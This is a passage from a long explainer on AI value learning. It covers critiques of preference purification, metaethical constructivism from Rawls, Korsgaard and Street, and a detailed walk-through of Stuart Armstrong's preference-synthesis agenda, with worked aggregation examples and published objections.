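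A more common approach is to work out what a person would have chosen without errors such as inattention or weak will, and to treat that as the real preference. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this assumes a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices. They see no good psychological basis for this assumption. Their criticism also applies to a value learner that tries to infer Ana's biases and subtract them. If an arbitrary number influenced her price for a keyboard, removing that influence may leave a range of acceptable prices rather than a single correct one. Infante and colleagues would prefer policy to make it easier for people to choose than to satisfy preferences that an expert has purified. An AI that took this advice would offer Ana a list of lunches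 and let her pick, but it would still have to put them in some order, and the order affects what she picks.

In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) questions the criticisms of preference purification, including the claim that purified preferences have no psychological basis. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification differently, treating coherence as a standard for a person's attitudes rather than something a hidden reasoner already achieves. This removes the inner agent, but a person's attitudes can usually become coherent in several ways, and the standard alone doesn't determine which to adopt.

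In emails to Sugden in 2015, Kahneman suggested asking people which of their conflicting answers better expresses their "true self", since he thought they often feel that one does. His example was a theatregoer who arrives to find they have lost either their ticket or the same amount in cash, and must decide whether to buy a ticket. In informal trials, people who considered the lost ticket first often refused to buy another, then changed their minds after considering the lost cash. People who considered the cash first decided to buy and didn't change their minds. Kahneman took this to mean that they trusted the answer about cash more. A value learner could use such judgments, which are meta-preferences, to decide which answers to count. Sugden doubted that people's views about their true selves are any more stable than their other views, and Kahneman's informal trials can't settle the matter.

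Kahneman also accepted that the method sometimes gives no answer. When asked about a disease that threatens 600 people, many prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 of them to a gamble on saving everyone. But many prefer the gamble when the same certain outcome is described as 400 deaths. When Kahneman showed people that their answers were inconsistent, they were dumbfounded, and neither answer seemed truer to them.

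The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes three kinds of gap in a person's preferences. A gap may have exactly one resolution, which the person could find by reflection or experience. It may have several, with nothing to determine which one the person will reach. Or it may have none, as when someone cannot say whether losing the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Plott's hypothesis implies that most gaps have one resolution. The experiments with sounds suggest that some have several, and that a question can determine which one a person reaches.

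In some domains, asking people for a preference partly creates the preference they report. The best evidence concerns prices, small bets and unfamiliar experiences, though question order can also shift moral judgments, and AI systems may change what people want over much longer periods. This doesn't imply that people have no values before anyone asks. In one experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they wanted to be paid to hear a scream, but not where they ranked it in a list of annoyances that included missing a bus and buying spoiled milk. A value learner could therefore rely on the ranking without having a good reason to trust the price.

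## What does constructivism in moral philosophy say, and does it fit value learning?

A value learner that relies on a person's rankings and ignores their prices has adopted a rule about which answers count. Constructivists in moral philosophy ask what could make such a rule correct when there is no independent fact for it to track. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), they hold that any truths about what people ought to do depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. Realists think a good procedure for answering moral questions tracks answers that already exist, as a thermometer tracks temperature, whereas constructivists think the correct procedure determines the answers, as an election determines the winner.

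### Rawls and the principles of justice

The political philosopher John Rawls brought the term "constructivism" into moral theory in *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory* (1980). He was worried about political disputes in which each side claims to see the moral truth and accuses the other of being blind to it. Citizens who disagree this way still have to live under the same institutions, so Rawls looked for a way for them to agree without settling whose values were true.

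Rawls's procedure is the original position, an imagined meeting at which people choose principles for their society without knowing their own class, talents or religion. Since anyone there may turn out to be poor or belong to a small sect, each person has a motive to protect both groups. Rawls argued that they would choose equal basic liberties for everyone. They would allow inequalities only if the better-paid positions were open to all and the worst-off gained from the inequalities. He conjectured that these principles are sound because the procedure yields them.

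The procedure has moral assumptions built into it. It hides people's class from them because Rawls thinks of citizens as free and equal, and an aristocrat who rejects that idea has no reason to accept the result. The philosopher Sharon Street calls views of this kind restricted constructivism. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a philosophy seminar, defines it as the view that certain judgments are correct if they survive a specified kind of scrutiny from the standpoint of other judgments that are already correct. Rawls could accept this limit, since his political theory takes no stand on metaphysics. Someone who wants to know where all reasons come from needs a version that doesn't assume any of them at the start.

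### Korsgaard and the standpoint of any agent

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Christine Korsgaard (1996) describes a lawyer whose rich client has died and left his money to medical research. Going through his papers, the lawyer finds a later, valid will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. If she destroyed it, she would disapprove of herself. But she has read David Hume and believes that people disapprove of injustice because unjust acts usually do harm. Destroying this will would do only good, so she begins to distrust her disapproval and thinks she should simply do what is useful. Korsgaard points out that wanting to do what is useful is also an inclination, so the lawyer can ask whether it, too, gives her a reason to act.

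Korsgaard holds that people can step back from any desire in this way, and that a desire gives them a reason only if they endorse it on reflection. Something has to settle whether they endorse it, and if an outside fact does, then realism is true. Korsgaard follows Immanuel Kant in concluding that the will must give itself a law, and that the only requirement on this law is that it be a law. This is how she reads Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on a principle they could will as a law.

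She admits that this doesn't yet amount to morality, because it leaves open what the law covers. Ana could make it her law to act on whatever she wants at the moment, in which case she would eat the cake, or to act in the interests of her whole life, in which case she would eat the salad. Only a law that covers every rational being would also require her to consider the cook.

Korsgaard argues that anyone who values anything must value humanity, meaning the capacity to choose ends for reasons. People treat their goals as worth pursuing because they have chosen them, so they must already think their capacity to choose matters. Others have the same capacity, and valuing it only in oneself would be incoherent. A member of the Mafia may value himself as a loyal mafioso, but on this argument he can't justify his conduct by any principle he could will for everyone. If Korsgaard is right, every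 agent arrives at the same basic moral requirements, whatever they valued at the start.

Critics reply that the value of humanity is an unacknowledged realist assumption. They also point out that a condition of something's value need not be valuable itself. A rescue is valuable only because somebody was in danger, but the danger wasn't valuable. Korsgaard answers that some principles are part of acting for reasons and need no further support. In her view, someone who follows no principle at all has failed to act, just as a building that can't shelter anyone has failed to be a house.

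The philosopher David Enoch attacked this answer in 2006. He imagined a "shmagent", which closely resembles an agent but lacks the aims essential to agency. If told that it is breaking the rules of action, the shmagent can reply that it was never trying to act, only to "shmact". Similarly, a chess player who moves a rook diagonally can say that he is playing "shmess". Showing that he should follow the rules of chess requires a reason for him to play chess, and Enoch thinks we likewise need a reason to be agents.

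Some defenders answer that nobody can ask for a reason without already being an agent, so the question can't come from outside agency. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues instead that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. Parents, for example, have duties to their children whether or not they had a good reason to become parents. This seems a fair answer to Enoch's demand, but it defends only the norms that actually come with agency. It doesn't support Korsgaard's harder step, from a law for oneself to a law that covers everyone.

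### Street and the standpoint of one person

Street keeps the idea that reasons come from an agent's own standpoint but drops the claim that all standpoints lead to the same conclusions. Guardo quotes her definition in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*. Roughly, Ana has a reason to skip the cake if the judgment that she has one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgments about reasons. A person who valued different things would have different reasons. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (2010), Street rejects the usual procedural definition of constructivism and instead defines it by this practical standpoint.

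Street explains scrutiny with a traveller who judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, that a plane is the only way to get there, and that she has no reason at all to board one. Street thinks nobody could hold all three judgments together in full awareness. Someone who claimed to hold them would not really be judging that she had to get to Rome. So valuing something brings standards with it, and what they require can depend on facts the person doesn't know. If a plane is the only way, the traveller has a reason to board it even if she believes there is a train. People can therefore be wrong about their own reasons, but only by standards that come from their own attitudes.

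Cases where a person's judgments conflict are harder. *Applications in Metaethics* gives the example of Beth, who judges that she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chili in front of her and also conclusive reason to live a long, healthy life. Unknown to her, the chili contains peanuts, and she has a fatal allergy to them. Street would favour the deeper judgment, where depth depends on how strongly Beth holds a judgment and how central it is to her other judgments. Presumably her judgment about living a long, healthy life is deeper, so it overrides the one about eating the chili.

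Suppose that the Roman emperor Caligula wants above all to torture people for fun. He has made no mistake about the facts, and his values are consistent with one another. Korsgaard would say that he has missed something that every agent is committed to. But Guardo reports that Street accepts that an ideally coherent Caligula would have conclusive reason to torture. Many philosophers think this refutes her view. Street replies that probably no real human meets these conditions, and that someone who did would be so unlike us that the conclusion would seem less strange if we imagined him in detail. She can also say that Caligula's reasons don't oblige other people to let him act on them, and that their own values give them every reason to stop him.

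These replies may be enough for a theory of reasons. The appeal to rarity is less reassuring for AI designers, because a user can have a settled wish to hurt somebody without being perfectly coherent. An AI that served only that user's reasons, as Street understands them, might help him. The designers have their own reasons not to build such an AI, but then the limit on its behavior comes from their values, and they should say so instead of presenting it as something found in the user's values.

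### Does constructivism need a normative truth to start from?

Street says that her account uses no substantive normative assumptions, only an understanding of what it is to value something. *Applications in Metaethics* challenges this with a case in which one person judges another's reasons. If Ana judges that Ben has conclusive reason to get to Rome, and a plane is the only way, then by Ana's lights Ben has a reason to board one. It doesn't follow that Ben has such a reason, since Ana might be wrong about what matters to him. Yet when people judge their own reasons, Street moves from what they have reason to do by their own lights to what they have reason to do. To accept this inference but reject the one about Ben, she has to assume that people's own judgments have an authority over their reasons that other people's judgments lack.

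Street's defence is that the question was about this person's reasons, and that a person is in an important sense identical with what she values most strongly and centrally. According to the handout, this is another assumption about what matters. That seems right, although most people would accept the assumption.

Southwood, in *Constructivism and the normativity of practical reason*, argues that constructivists in general need norms of construction with more authority than the rules of snakes and ladders, or nobody would have to care about the result. But these norms must also come before all reasons, because the construction is supposed to explain where reasons come from. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, concludes that Street's theory can't do without substantive assumptions and that it is a form of relativism rather than a new position. Schwartz and Velasco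 (2019) note that other critics have classed constructivism as a kind of realism. For a designer, the classification matters less than the need for substantive assumptions, because a value learner also needs one to make the output of its rules count as the person's values.

### Matching the parts

The constructivists' theories and a value learner of Armstrong's kind have corresponding parts.

| | Rawls | Korsgaard | Street | Value learner |
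|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Citizens, seen as free and equal | Any agent who can reflect | One person's judgments about reasons | One person's choices, statements and preferences |
| Procedure | Choosing principles without knowing one's own position | Asking whether one could will a principle as a law | Testing each judgment against the person's others | Rules for combining the evidence |
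| Output | Principles of justice | Moral requirements that bind everyone | That person's reasons | A representation of that person's values |
| What makes the output correct | People in the original position would choose it | Agency itself requires it | It survives scrutiny from the person's own standpoint | The rules produced it, and the designers can defend the rules |

Street's theory is the closest match. It starts from one person's attitudes and doesn't assume that everyone's will lead to the same result. It also explains how a value learner can be wrong without a hidden true reward. If an AI can see the label on the chili but infers from Beth's enthusiasm that she should eat it, the AI has made a mistake by her own standards. Warning her would serve her better than passing the bowl, and we can say this without claiming that she already had a complete utility function.

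Constructivism and value learning differ in who sets the rules. In Street's account, a person's reasons are scrutinized by that person's own standards. In a value learner, the designers decide which evidence to use, how to weigh a considered statement against a habit, and what to do when two preferences conflict. This puts them in Ana's position when she judges what Ben has reason to do. A rule that always puts health above pleasure might give Beth sensible lunches, but those choices would reflect the designers' standpoint unless hers supports the rule.

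Designers can narrow this gap by consulting people's meta-preferences, as in Armstrong's synthesis. If Beth wants her calm judgments to overrule her cravings, the rule that favours those judgments is partly her own. But her wish can't affect anything until some rule sets its weight, and Beth can't supply every rule herself.

Street also assumes that there are facts about what a person judges, how strongly, and how centrally. The experiments on preference reversal and choice blindness make this doubtful for some of the attitudes that a value learner would use. If a question about ten cents partly creates someone's price for hearing a scream, the person had no prior judgment about the price to check against their other judgments. Street constructs reasons from a psychology she takes as given, but a value learner may have to construct part of that psychology too. Her assumption is more plausible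 for attitudes like Beth's concern for her life, which doesn't depend on how a question is worded.

Even when the judgments are settled, their depth may not be. Street names strength and centrality but gives no formula for combining them. Suppose researchers could score both from 0 to 1. Ana's judgment that she has reason to eat the cake gets 0.9 for strength and 0.2 for centrality, and her judgment that she has reason to protect her health gets 0.5 and 0.8. If strength has weight w and centrality has weight 1 − w, the totals are

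cake: 0.2 + 0.7w  health: 0.8 − 0.3w.

Health wins if w is below 0.6, and cake wins if it is above. The idea of valuing does not determine w. A program that orders Ana's lunch will behave as if w had a definite value, even though a philosopher can leave it vague.

### Which construction should the designers encode?

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that programming a constructive procedure to deliver values only moves the arguments about what is valuable to the procedure itself. Korsgaard, T. M. Scanlon and Jürgen Habermas all defend constructive procedures, but they disagree radically about what such a procedure delivers, and data about human behaviour can't show which of them is right. The results may also change as AI changes the world in which people reason, so a procedure that seemed acceptable when the designers fixed it may not remain acceptable.

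This is part of a wider case against any fixed specification of values. Spizzirri argues that meta-preferences cannot settle conflicts between values, because they are themselves values and conflict in the same way. Appealing to still higher preferences either goes on forever or ends in an arbitrary choice.

*Applications in Metaethics* raises another possibility while discussing a similar regress in Street's theory, which is that one attitude might support claims at several levels. Suppose Ana wants her calm judgments to decide what counts, and when she is calm she also approves of that rule. Her approval then ends the regress. But this test may not pick out a single rule, because a rule that favours her strongest urges might also pass it if her strongest urge is to be left alone to follow her urges.

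Constructivists do disagree, as Caligula's case shows, but the choice between their views is less stark for someone building an assistant for one person than their disagreement suggests. They are partly answering different questions. Rawls wanted principles for a society's institutions, Scanlon asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject, and Street asks what reasons one individual has. Nobody has to decide between them to order Ana's lunch, and Korsgaard also permits people to act on desires that survive reflection. The choice becomes pressing when a user's wishes would harm somebody, or when one system has to serve many people who disagree.

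In another way, Spizzirri's objection doesn't go far enough, because choosing one school of constructivism would still leave the designers with open questions, such as the value of w in Street's version. Rawls's procedure is just as sensitive to detail. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment, but had people assume they had an equal chance of being anyone in the society. He concluded that they would maximise average well-being, which could allow the worst-off to lose if others gained enough.

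The objection therefore shows that constructivism won't supply a ready-made procedure with a special claim to be correct. This is less of a problem for Armstrong, who never expected the data to determine the procedure. There can still be good reasons for a choice that the evidence doesn't force, such as the bookmaker's choice to go by the official result. Designers could also run several defensible procedures on the same person. If they all lead to the conclusion that Beth should avoid the chili, it hardly matters which one the machine uses.

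Spizzirri would prefer a system that keeps developing its values, and the concepts it uses to express them, through its interactions with people. Spizzirri leaves open whether anyone can build one. Such a system could correct a rule that had stopped making sense. But its values would probably develop differently among flatterers than among critics, and its designers would have to choose whom it interacted with.

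## How would Armstrong's preference synthesis work?

Armstrong's 2019 agenda sets out one such procedure step by step, including the parts he considers arbitrary. The procedure considers one person over a short period and produces a utility function that scores every possible state of the world. He chose a utility function partly because he expects it to be more stable than people's actual preferences. He asks only that the result be adequate, because he thinks a search for the most elegant synthesis would tempt designers to discard preferences that don't fit.

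In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong divides the work into finding the pieces of a person's preferences and fitting them together. People tend to have strong opinions about how to fit the pieces together, because they can see how that step works and would do it differently. Armstrong considers finding the pieces more important, since it determines what there is to fit together.

### Finding partial preferences

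Suppose Ana is going to see a film and would like Ben to come. Her mental model of the evening contains the film, herself and Ben, who is either there or not. She would judge the evening better with him even if almost everything else in the universe were different. Armstrong calls this judgment a partial preference because it compares situations that differ in one respect and covers only a small part of what she cares about. Other examples are wishing to be rich instead of poor and avoiding an alley for fear of muggers.

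Armstrong's early formal definition compared situations only two at a time, so it could not express "the more people smile, the better". A revised definition allows chains, in which three smiles are better than two, and two are better than one. It also allows circles, as when someone thinks that Australia's coastal cities get nicer the further you go clockwise. In that case, the method gives every city on the circle the same utility.

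Armstrong says that treating these judgments as Ana's preferences is a normative assumption, and that nothing compels anyone to make it. The theorem he proved with Mindermann doesn't rule the assumption out, because the theorem is about behaviour and the assumption relies on mental models, which are internal to a person. Alice makes the same call at the poker table whether she wants Bob's money or is romantically interested in him, but she imagines a different good outcome in each case. The assumption therefore conflicts with any theory of mind on which only inputs and outputs matter.

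Armstrong looks for preferences in people's mental models because these seem a better guide than what people say or do. People sometimes knowingly lie about what they want, and they often fail to do what they think best. But some models are unconscious, and these are harder to classify. Most people fear touching a fire and are glad they do, while someone who fears flying may wish the fear would go away. On a roller coaster, people want to feel some fear, but not a crippling amount. Armstrong would count all three fears as partial preferences and use people's other preferences to determine how much each one matters.

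Ana has only a few of these models in her head at any moment. To find the rest, the AI would have to work out how she would answer a very large number of one-step hypotheticals, which are short imagined questions meant to elicit a preference without changing her much.

It would also have to know what the models are about. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem, and in Ana's case it means working out which brain activity stands for "Ben", "rich" or "I wish". Armstrong proposes to settle this by prediction. If a pattern of brain activity stands for rabbits, it should help to predict that a rabbit is nearby or that she is about to talk about one. If a researcher labels a pattern "hunger" but it appears only when people are having sex, the label is wrong. The test needn't give sharp definitions. Ana's concept of a cinema may be vague, but it involves darkness and a projector, and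 it clearly fits the building on the high street better than it fits the Sahara.

A prediction test can go wrong if the researcher is free to define the internal pattern in any way, because a sufficiently elaborate definition will match anything. Armstrong compares this to overfitting, in which a statistical model fits the random quirks of its data. One reader of the agenda pointed out that the AI has its own concepts, so somebody must also connect Ana's concepts to those. The reader then asked why, once both problems were solved, the designers couldn't just have the AI pursue whatever people mean by "human values". That shortcut would work only if people's concept of human values were definite enough to act on, which Armstrong denies.

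Better neuroscience would help with all of this. Armstrong imagines people writing down their thoughts while researchers look for matching changes in the brain. In the meantime, an AI might infer some of the models indirectly, from what people say when they have no motive to lie and from what psychologists already know. This leaves a large gap in the proposal, because every later step takes the partial preferences as given.

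### Weighting and extending them

Each partial preference also needs a weight for how strongly the person holds it. Armstrong would lower the weights of preferences about extreme situations, such as heaven and hell or a world where plants are conscious. Ana may be quite certain what she would want if plants could feel, but the procedure would still discount her answer because her usual associations with the word "plant" may not hold in that world. Armstrong attributes this doubt to the procedure, not to the person.

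Some preferences rest on factual mistakes. If Ana wants to go out with a man because she thinks it would make her happy and respected, the procedure records happiness and respect as her preferences. If she is wrong about him, an AI with her synthesised values would steer her away from him.

Each partial preference covers few situations, so the next step is to group similar ones and extend each group to all possible worlds. A fear of muggers might become a general dislike of pain, violence and theft. Armstrong expects machine learning to do most of this, much as a program learns from labelled photographs how to sort new ones. The person's own concepts could supply some of the labels. If Ana strongly wishes to be free of bias, that is a reason to group together the preferences she would consider biased.

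Some concepts don't extend well to new situations. A preference for "natural" food has no obvious meaning in a world of synthetic farms. Armstrong would fall back on the qualities people usually associate with the word, such as being healthy, traditional and non-polluting, since those still apply. Someone who objects to genetic modification might accept the same crop if breeders had produced it by selection, depending on why they object.

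The extended preferences also need a common scale, and the choice of scale can matter more than the weights. *Toy model piece #2*, one of a series of posts in which Armstrong worked out the details, considers one preference that singles out a best world and another that singles out a worst world. The scale gives each preference an average of 0 and a maximum of 1. With 100 possible worlds, the first preference gives the best world a score of 1 and every other world −1/99. The second gives the worst world −99 and every other world 1. When the scores are added, the second preference has far more influence than the first. Armstrong finds this acceptable and even desirable, because the second preference rules out only one world if it prevails, whereas the first rules out all but one. That is a good reason, but a more adventurous designer could choose another scale.

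### Adding them up

Armstrong expects most contradictions between preferences to disappear once each preference has a weight, because two preferences are rarely exact opposites. His example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who might combine charity work with aggressive online games.

Armstrong first planned to turn each partial preference into a utility function and add them all together. In *Toy model piece #5* he shows why this fails. Suppose there are five comparisons of equal weight, in which A beats B and C, and B beats C, D and E. If the winner of each comparison gains half a point and the loser loses half a point, A and B both end up with 1 point, even though A beat B. If B also beats a sixth option, it overtakes A. The method is like ranking tennis players by wins minus losses without looking at whom they played.

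His replacement treats each comparison as a claim about how far apart two utilities should be. Suppose preference i has weight wᵢ and ranks outcome H above outcome G. Let Ûᵢ be the scaled utility function for that preference alone, and U the overall utility function. The rule chooses the U that minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ × average of [wᵢ(Ûᵢ(H) − Ûᵢ(G)) − (U(H) − U(G))]²,

where the average runs over all the pairs that preference i compares. If it compares only two outcomes, the scaled gap is 1, and its term becomes

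wᵢ × [wᵢ − (U(H) − U(G))]².

Armstrong calls the total an energy, and each comparison behaves like a spring. The weight inside the bracket is the spring's natural length, the gap it pushes or pulls toward, and the weight outside is its stiffness. He uses one number for both because he thinks people who prefer H only slightly usually don't mind much which option they get, though he accepts that the two weights could differ in other kinds of agent.

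In the example with five comparisons, this rule puts A and C 4/3 apart, with B halfway between them and D and E each 1 below B. The rule balances the direct and indirect evidence about A and C instead of adding it up.

The rule can't rank two options against each other unless a chain of comparisons connects them. Armstrong gives each unconnected group of options the same average utility because, as he told a reader who asked, there is no information to distinguish the groups. This can produce strange results. A reader of an earlier version imagined someone who wants more social connection in a world where everybody has food and shelter, and who would want a good safety net if they were destitute. These preferences concern different worlds, so the method gives comfort and destitution the same average score. One comparison between the groups would fix this, but only if somebody thinks to ask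 for it.

### Three options and a small change of rule

Suppose Ana can stay in (A), go to the cinema (B) or go dancing (C). She prefers the cinema to staying in with weight 4, and dancing to the cinema with weight 2. But she prefers staying in to dancing with weight 1, because dancing makes her self-conscious. These preferences form a cycle, so no utilities can match all three preferences.

A simplified rule leaves out the stiffness and just fits each gap to its stated weight. Set the utility of staying in to 0, and write b for the cinema and c for dancing. The rule minimises

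(4 − b)² + (2 − (c − b))² + (1 + c)².

The minimum is where 2b − c = 2 and 2c − b = 1, which gives b = 5/3 and c = 4/3, so the cinema wins narrowly.

Now suppose Ana has a meta-preference that self-consciousness shouldn't decide how she spends her evenings. If this deletes the third comparison, the other two no longer conflict, so b = 4 and c = 6, and she goes dancing. But a programmer might instead set the comparison's weight to zero and leave it in the sum, where it would count as a judgement that dancing and staying in are equally good. The last term then becomes c², which pulls the value of dancing towards that of staying in, and b and c both come out at 2.

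Armstrong's own rule includes the stiffness, so it minimises

4(4 − b)² + 2(2 − (c − b))² + (1 + c)².

This gives b = c = 3, a tie from the start. A weight of zero removes the third term, so setting a comparison's weight to zero has the same effect as deleting the comparison.

| Rule | Third comparison | Staying in | Cinema | Dancing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half points, as in his first plan | Kept | 0 | 5/2 | 2 | Cinema |
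| Half points, as in his first plan | Deleted | 0 | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| Fit the gaps, no stiffness | Kept | 0 | 5/3 | 4/3 | Cinema |
| Fit the gaps, no stiffness | Weight zero | 0 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Fit the gaps, no stiffness | Deleted | 0 | 4 | 6 | Dancing |
| Armstrong's rule | Kept | 0 | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| Armstrong's rule | Deleted or weight zero | 0 | 4 | 6 | Dancing |

So a rule that looks minor decides where Ana goes. Armstrong's treatment of zero is more sensible here, but it has a drawback. A mother may insist that her two children inherit exactly equal shares. She wants a gap of zero between them, and Armstrong's rule gives a gap of zero no stiffness, so her insistence has no effect. A designer could fix this by giving each comparison two numbers, one for the gap and one for its stiffness, but would then have to find a way to measure both.

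Armstrong knows that the synthesis leaves many such choices open and hopes they don't matter much. If the approach is sound, different versions should give different but acceptable results, and a disastrous result would be evidence of a deeper problem. That is reasonable for an evening out, since Ana would enjoy either the film or the dancing. It is less reassuring if the three options are careers or cancer treatments, because the arithmetic is the same and she may live with the result for decades.

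### Preferences about oneself

Armstrong treats preferences about identity separately from preferences about the world. Ana may want somebody to understand black holes, which is a preference about the world, and she may also want to understand them herself, which is a preference about her identity. He thinks identity preferences are more fragile, and that adding all her preferences together could erase part of who she is in exchange for a large gain elsewhere.

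Armstrong therefore suggests using a smoothed minimum to combine identity preferences, so that the least satisfied one counts most. Suppose one way of life scores 10 for Ana's wish to be brave and 1 for her wish to be a loyal friend, and another scores 5 for each. Adding the scores favours the first by 11 to 10, but taking the minimum favours the second by 5 to 1. This special treatment is a precaution for cases where Ana's own trade-offs between the two kinds of preference are unclear. If they are clear, Armstrong would let them decide.

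*Full toy model for preference learning* combines the steps in an example about an invented robot, and shows why identity preferences are awkward. The robot sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins, and a second robot does the same job beside it. Before they start, the first robot is indifferent about which of them sorts an object. Once they start, it badly wants to do at least as well as its neighbour, and becomes indifferent again only after catching up. Its judgments before and during the work support different utility functions. If the robot has a strong meta-preference for trusting its later judgments, the synthesis will use them, even if the robot wrongly expects to stay indifferent.

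### Preferences about preferences

An ordinary meta-preference raises or lowers the weights of the preferences below it. The procedure first combines a person's meta-preferences by the same method it uses for other preferences, then applies the result. A meta-preference doesn't automatically override the preferences below it. For example, a vague wish to live up to some formal standard need not overrule a strong love for a particular person.

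The robot has two meta-preferences of this kind. The first is that its preferences about cubes and eggs should mirror each other, and the second is that only preferences involving the bins should matter. The second outweighs the robot's weaker preferences about objects on a conveyor belt, so it deletes them completely. The first moves the remaining weights towards symmetry but is too weak to make them equal.

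The robot has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg on the floor, so the rule about unconnected groups gave eggs in some positions on the belt a positive value, when common sense would make it zero or negative. Armstrong calls these values very odd. Applying the robot's meta-preferences deletes the belt preferences and so removes these values. But this works only because the robot has the right meta-preference, and another robot might have kept the odd values.

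A person may also have preferences about the synthesis itself. For example, the robot's answers vary with the wording of the question, and it would like the procedure to give less weight to the variable answers. So the procedure reduces each weight by its standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers vary, and calculates a new utility function. How far the new function replaces the old one depends on the weight of the robot's wish compared with a default weight for the standard procedure. The designer has to supply that default weight because it is not part of the robot's psychology, just as someone had to supply the w that balanced strength against centrality in Street's account of reasons.

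Armstrong lets a person's preferences about synthesis change the rules but not dictate the result. For example, a person can ask for simple preferences to get extra weight, but can't require the final utility function to be simple. He also keeps a standard method at every level, so the procedure always reaches an answer even if the person's preferences about synthesis contradict one another.

*Full toy model* illustrates Armstrong's method but doesn't test it. He looked for a real machine-learning agent with overlapping, slightly contradictory models that he could inspect, and couldn't find a suitable one, so he wrote the robot's preferences himself. He also assumes that machine learning would recognise which differences between the robot's answers are noise.

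### What the designer decides and what the person decides

The person supplies more of the content than in most proposals, and the designer supplies most of the form.

| Step | The designer chooses | The person's own preferences choose |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the pieces | To count judgments in mental models, and which questions may elicit them | Which outcomes are better, and by how much |
| Weighting | The common scale, and the discount for extreme situations | Trade-offs the person has already considered |
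| Extending | The learning method | Some of the categories, such as what counts as a bias |
| Adding up | The default formula, and equal averages for unconnected groups | Changes to the formula, if the person has views about it |
| Identity | To treat it separately, with a smoothed minimum | Which parts of identity matter, and their price in other goods |
| Meta-preferences | The order of levels, and the weight of the default rules | Which lower preferences to strengthen or weaken |

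Armstrong built into the design only the distinctions he thought vital to get right. He left out those between selfish and altruistic preferences and between moral and other preferences, because a person who cares about them can introduce them through meta-preferences. The interview gives the example of long-term and short-term wants. By default, Ana's wish to be thin has no priority over her wish for the cake in front of her, but most people have a meta-preference that favours the long term, which would give her wish to be thin more weight.

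The right-hand column is often empty in practice. Armstrong concedes that most people have not thought deeply about how to synthesise preferences, so designers may be unable to avoid overriding them. He asks designers to notice when they do this. He also accepts that the result will be no better than the person. The procedure removes preferences that rest on factual errors, but it will still give a bigot a bigoted utility function.

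In 2019 Armstrong put the chance that this route could lead to a safe AI at "10+%", and the chance that some of the ideas would be very useful to other approaches at 95%. He gave no calculation for either. He saw many gaps in the implementation but no large gaps in the concept. He added that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, who hoped to make great progress on AI in a summer, could have said the same.

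### Objections to the procedure

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, objected to the step that extends partial preferences to all possible worlds. He values positive conscious experiences, but he can't look at an arbitrary physical system and tell whether it contains a mind having one. Standard machine learning doesn't seem able to solve this problem, because it is philosophical and there are no agreed examples to learn from. He would rather find out what people are doing when they do philosophy and teach that to an AI.

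Armstrong replied that the problem belongs to symbol grounding, and agreed that machine learning could not yet solve it. This moves the difficulty to an earlier step without reducing it. Grounding by prediction works for rabbits because people can check whether a rabbit is there, but nobody can check in the same way whether an unfamiliar machine is happy. The procedure could still give its answer a low weight, and Armstrong suggests a slight penalty for ambiguous situations so that the AI tends to avoid them. But avoiding every system that might be conscious would be a substantial decision.

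Dai also worried about people with poor meta-preferences. He would be less concerned about a philosopher such as William MacAskill, who tries to work out his values by careful argument, though even then the AI would have to learn how to do philosophy to follow him. Armstrong said that for people with terrible meta-preferences he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. He expected that MacAskill could see the point of what the procedure produced, but would find it ad hoc and not quite as he would like. Giving more weight to ordinary preferences is sensible, but it requires somebody other than the person to decide which meta-preferences are terrible.

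Steiner liked the outline more than most proposals for value learning, but thought it had too many hand-designed parts. For years, researchers tried to make computers recognise images by specifying features that made sense to people. They finally succeeded with larger models, far more computing power and almost no hand-designed features. Steiner expects value learning to go the same way, and compares Armstrong to an engineer who draws a dam before learning how water and concrete behave.

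Armstrong is less attached to the hand-made parts than this suggests. He says that if a sub-problem has no formal solution, applying a lot of machine learning to it may still work, provided the overall design makes sense. He lists his choices because any method has to make them, and other people can criticise only the ones they can see. Large models have continued to improve since 2019, which supports Steiner's position on grounding and extending preferences. This improvement doesn't help with the choice between the rows for Ana's evening, since a larger model would still have to use some rule, and its designers might not know which.

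Steiner's other objection concerns meta-reasoning. People say things about how they should reason that would be disastrous if an AI carried them out, so Steiner trusts the result less with each added layer of meta-reasoning. In Armstrong's scheme, the AI also gathers these opinions through separate short questions, as if the person forgot each answer before giving the next. Steiner would prefer an AI that builds a single explicit model of the person and gets its consistency from that model. A comment under *Full toy model for preference learning* gives a practical example. People find it hard to use a consistent scale when some things matter thousands of times more than others, and they don't realize they are doing it badly, so an AI would have to learn about the error from something other than their answers.

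The agenda limits the damage that meta-reasoning can do by letting meta-preferences change weights but not replace the whole system. Armstrong is also wary of conditional meta-preferences such as "if a long theory convinces me, I want to believe it", which would let a clever argument rewrite everything else. These limits make a disaster less likely, but they don't show that meta-preferences improve the result on average, which is what Steiner doubts.

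Some meta-preferences refer to themselves. "I want a simple moral system" is itself simple, so it could keep increasing its own weight. "I want complexity in my values" is also simple, so it could undermine itself. Armstrong avoids such loops by arranging meta-preferences in levels and letting each one affect only those at lower levels. He admits that this leaves out preferences that are about themselves. He thinks techniques for reasoning under logical uncertainty could handle the outright paradoxes.

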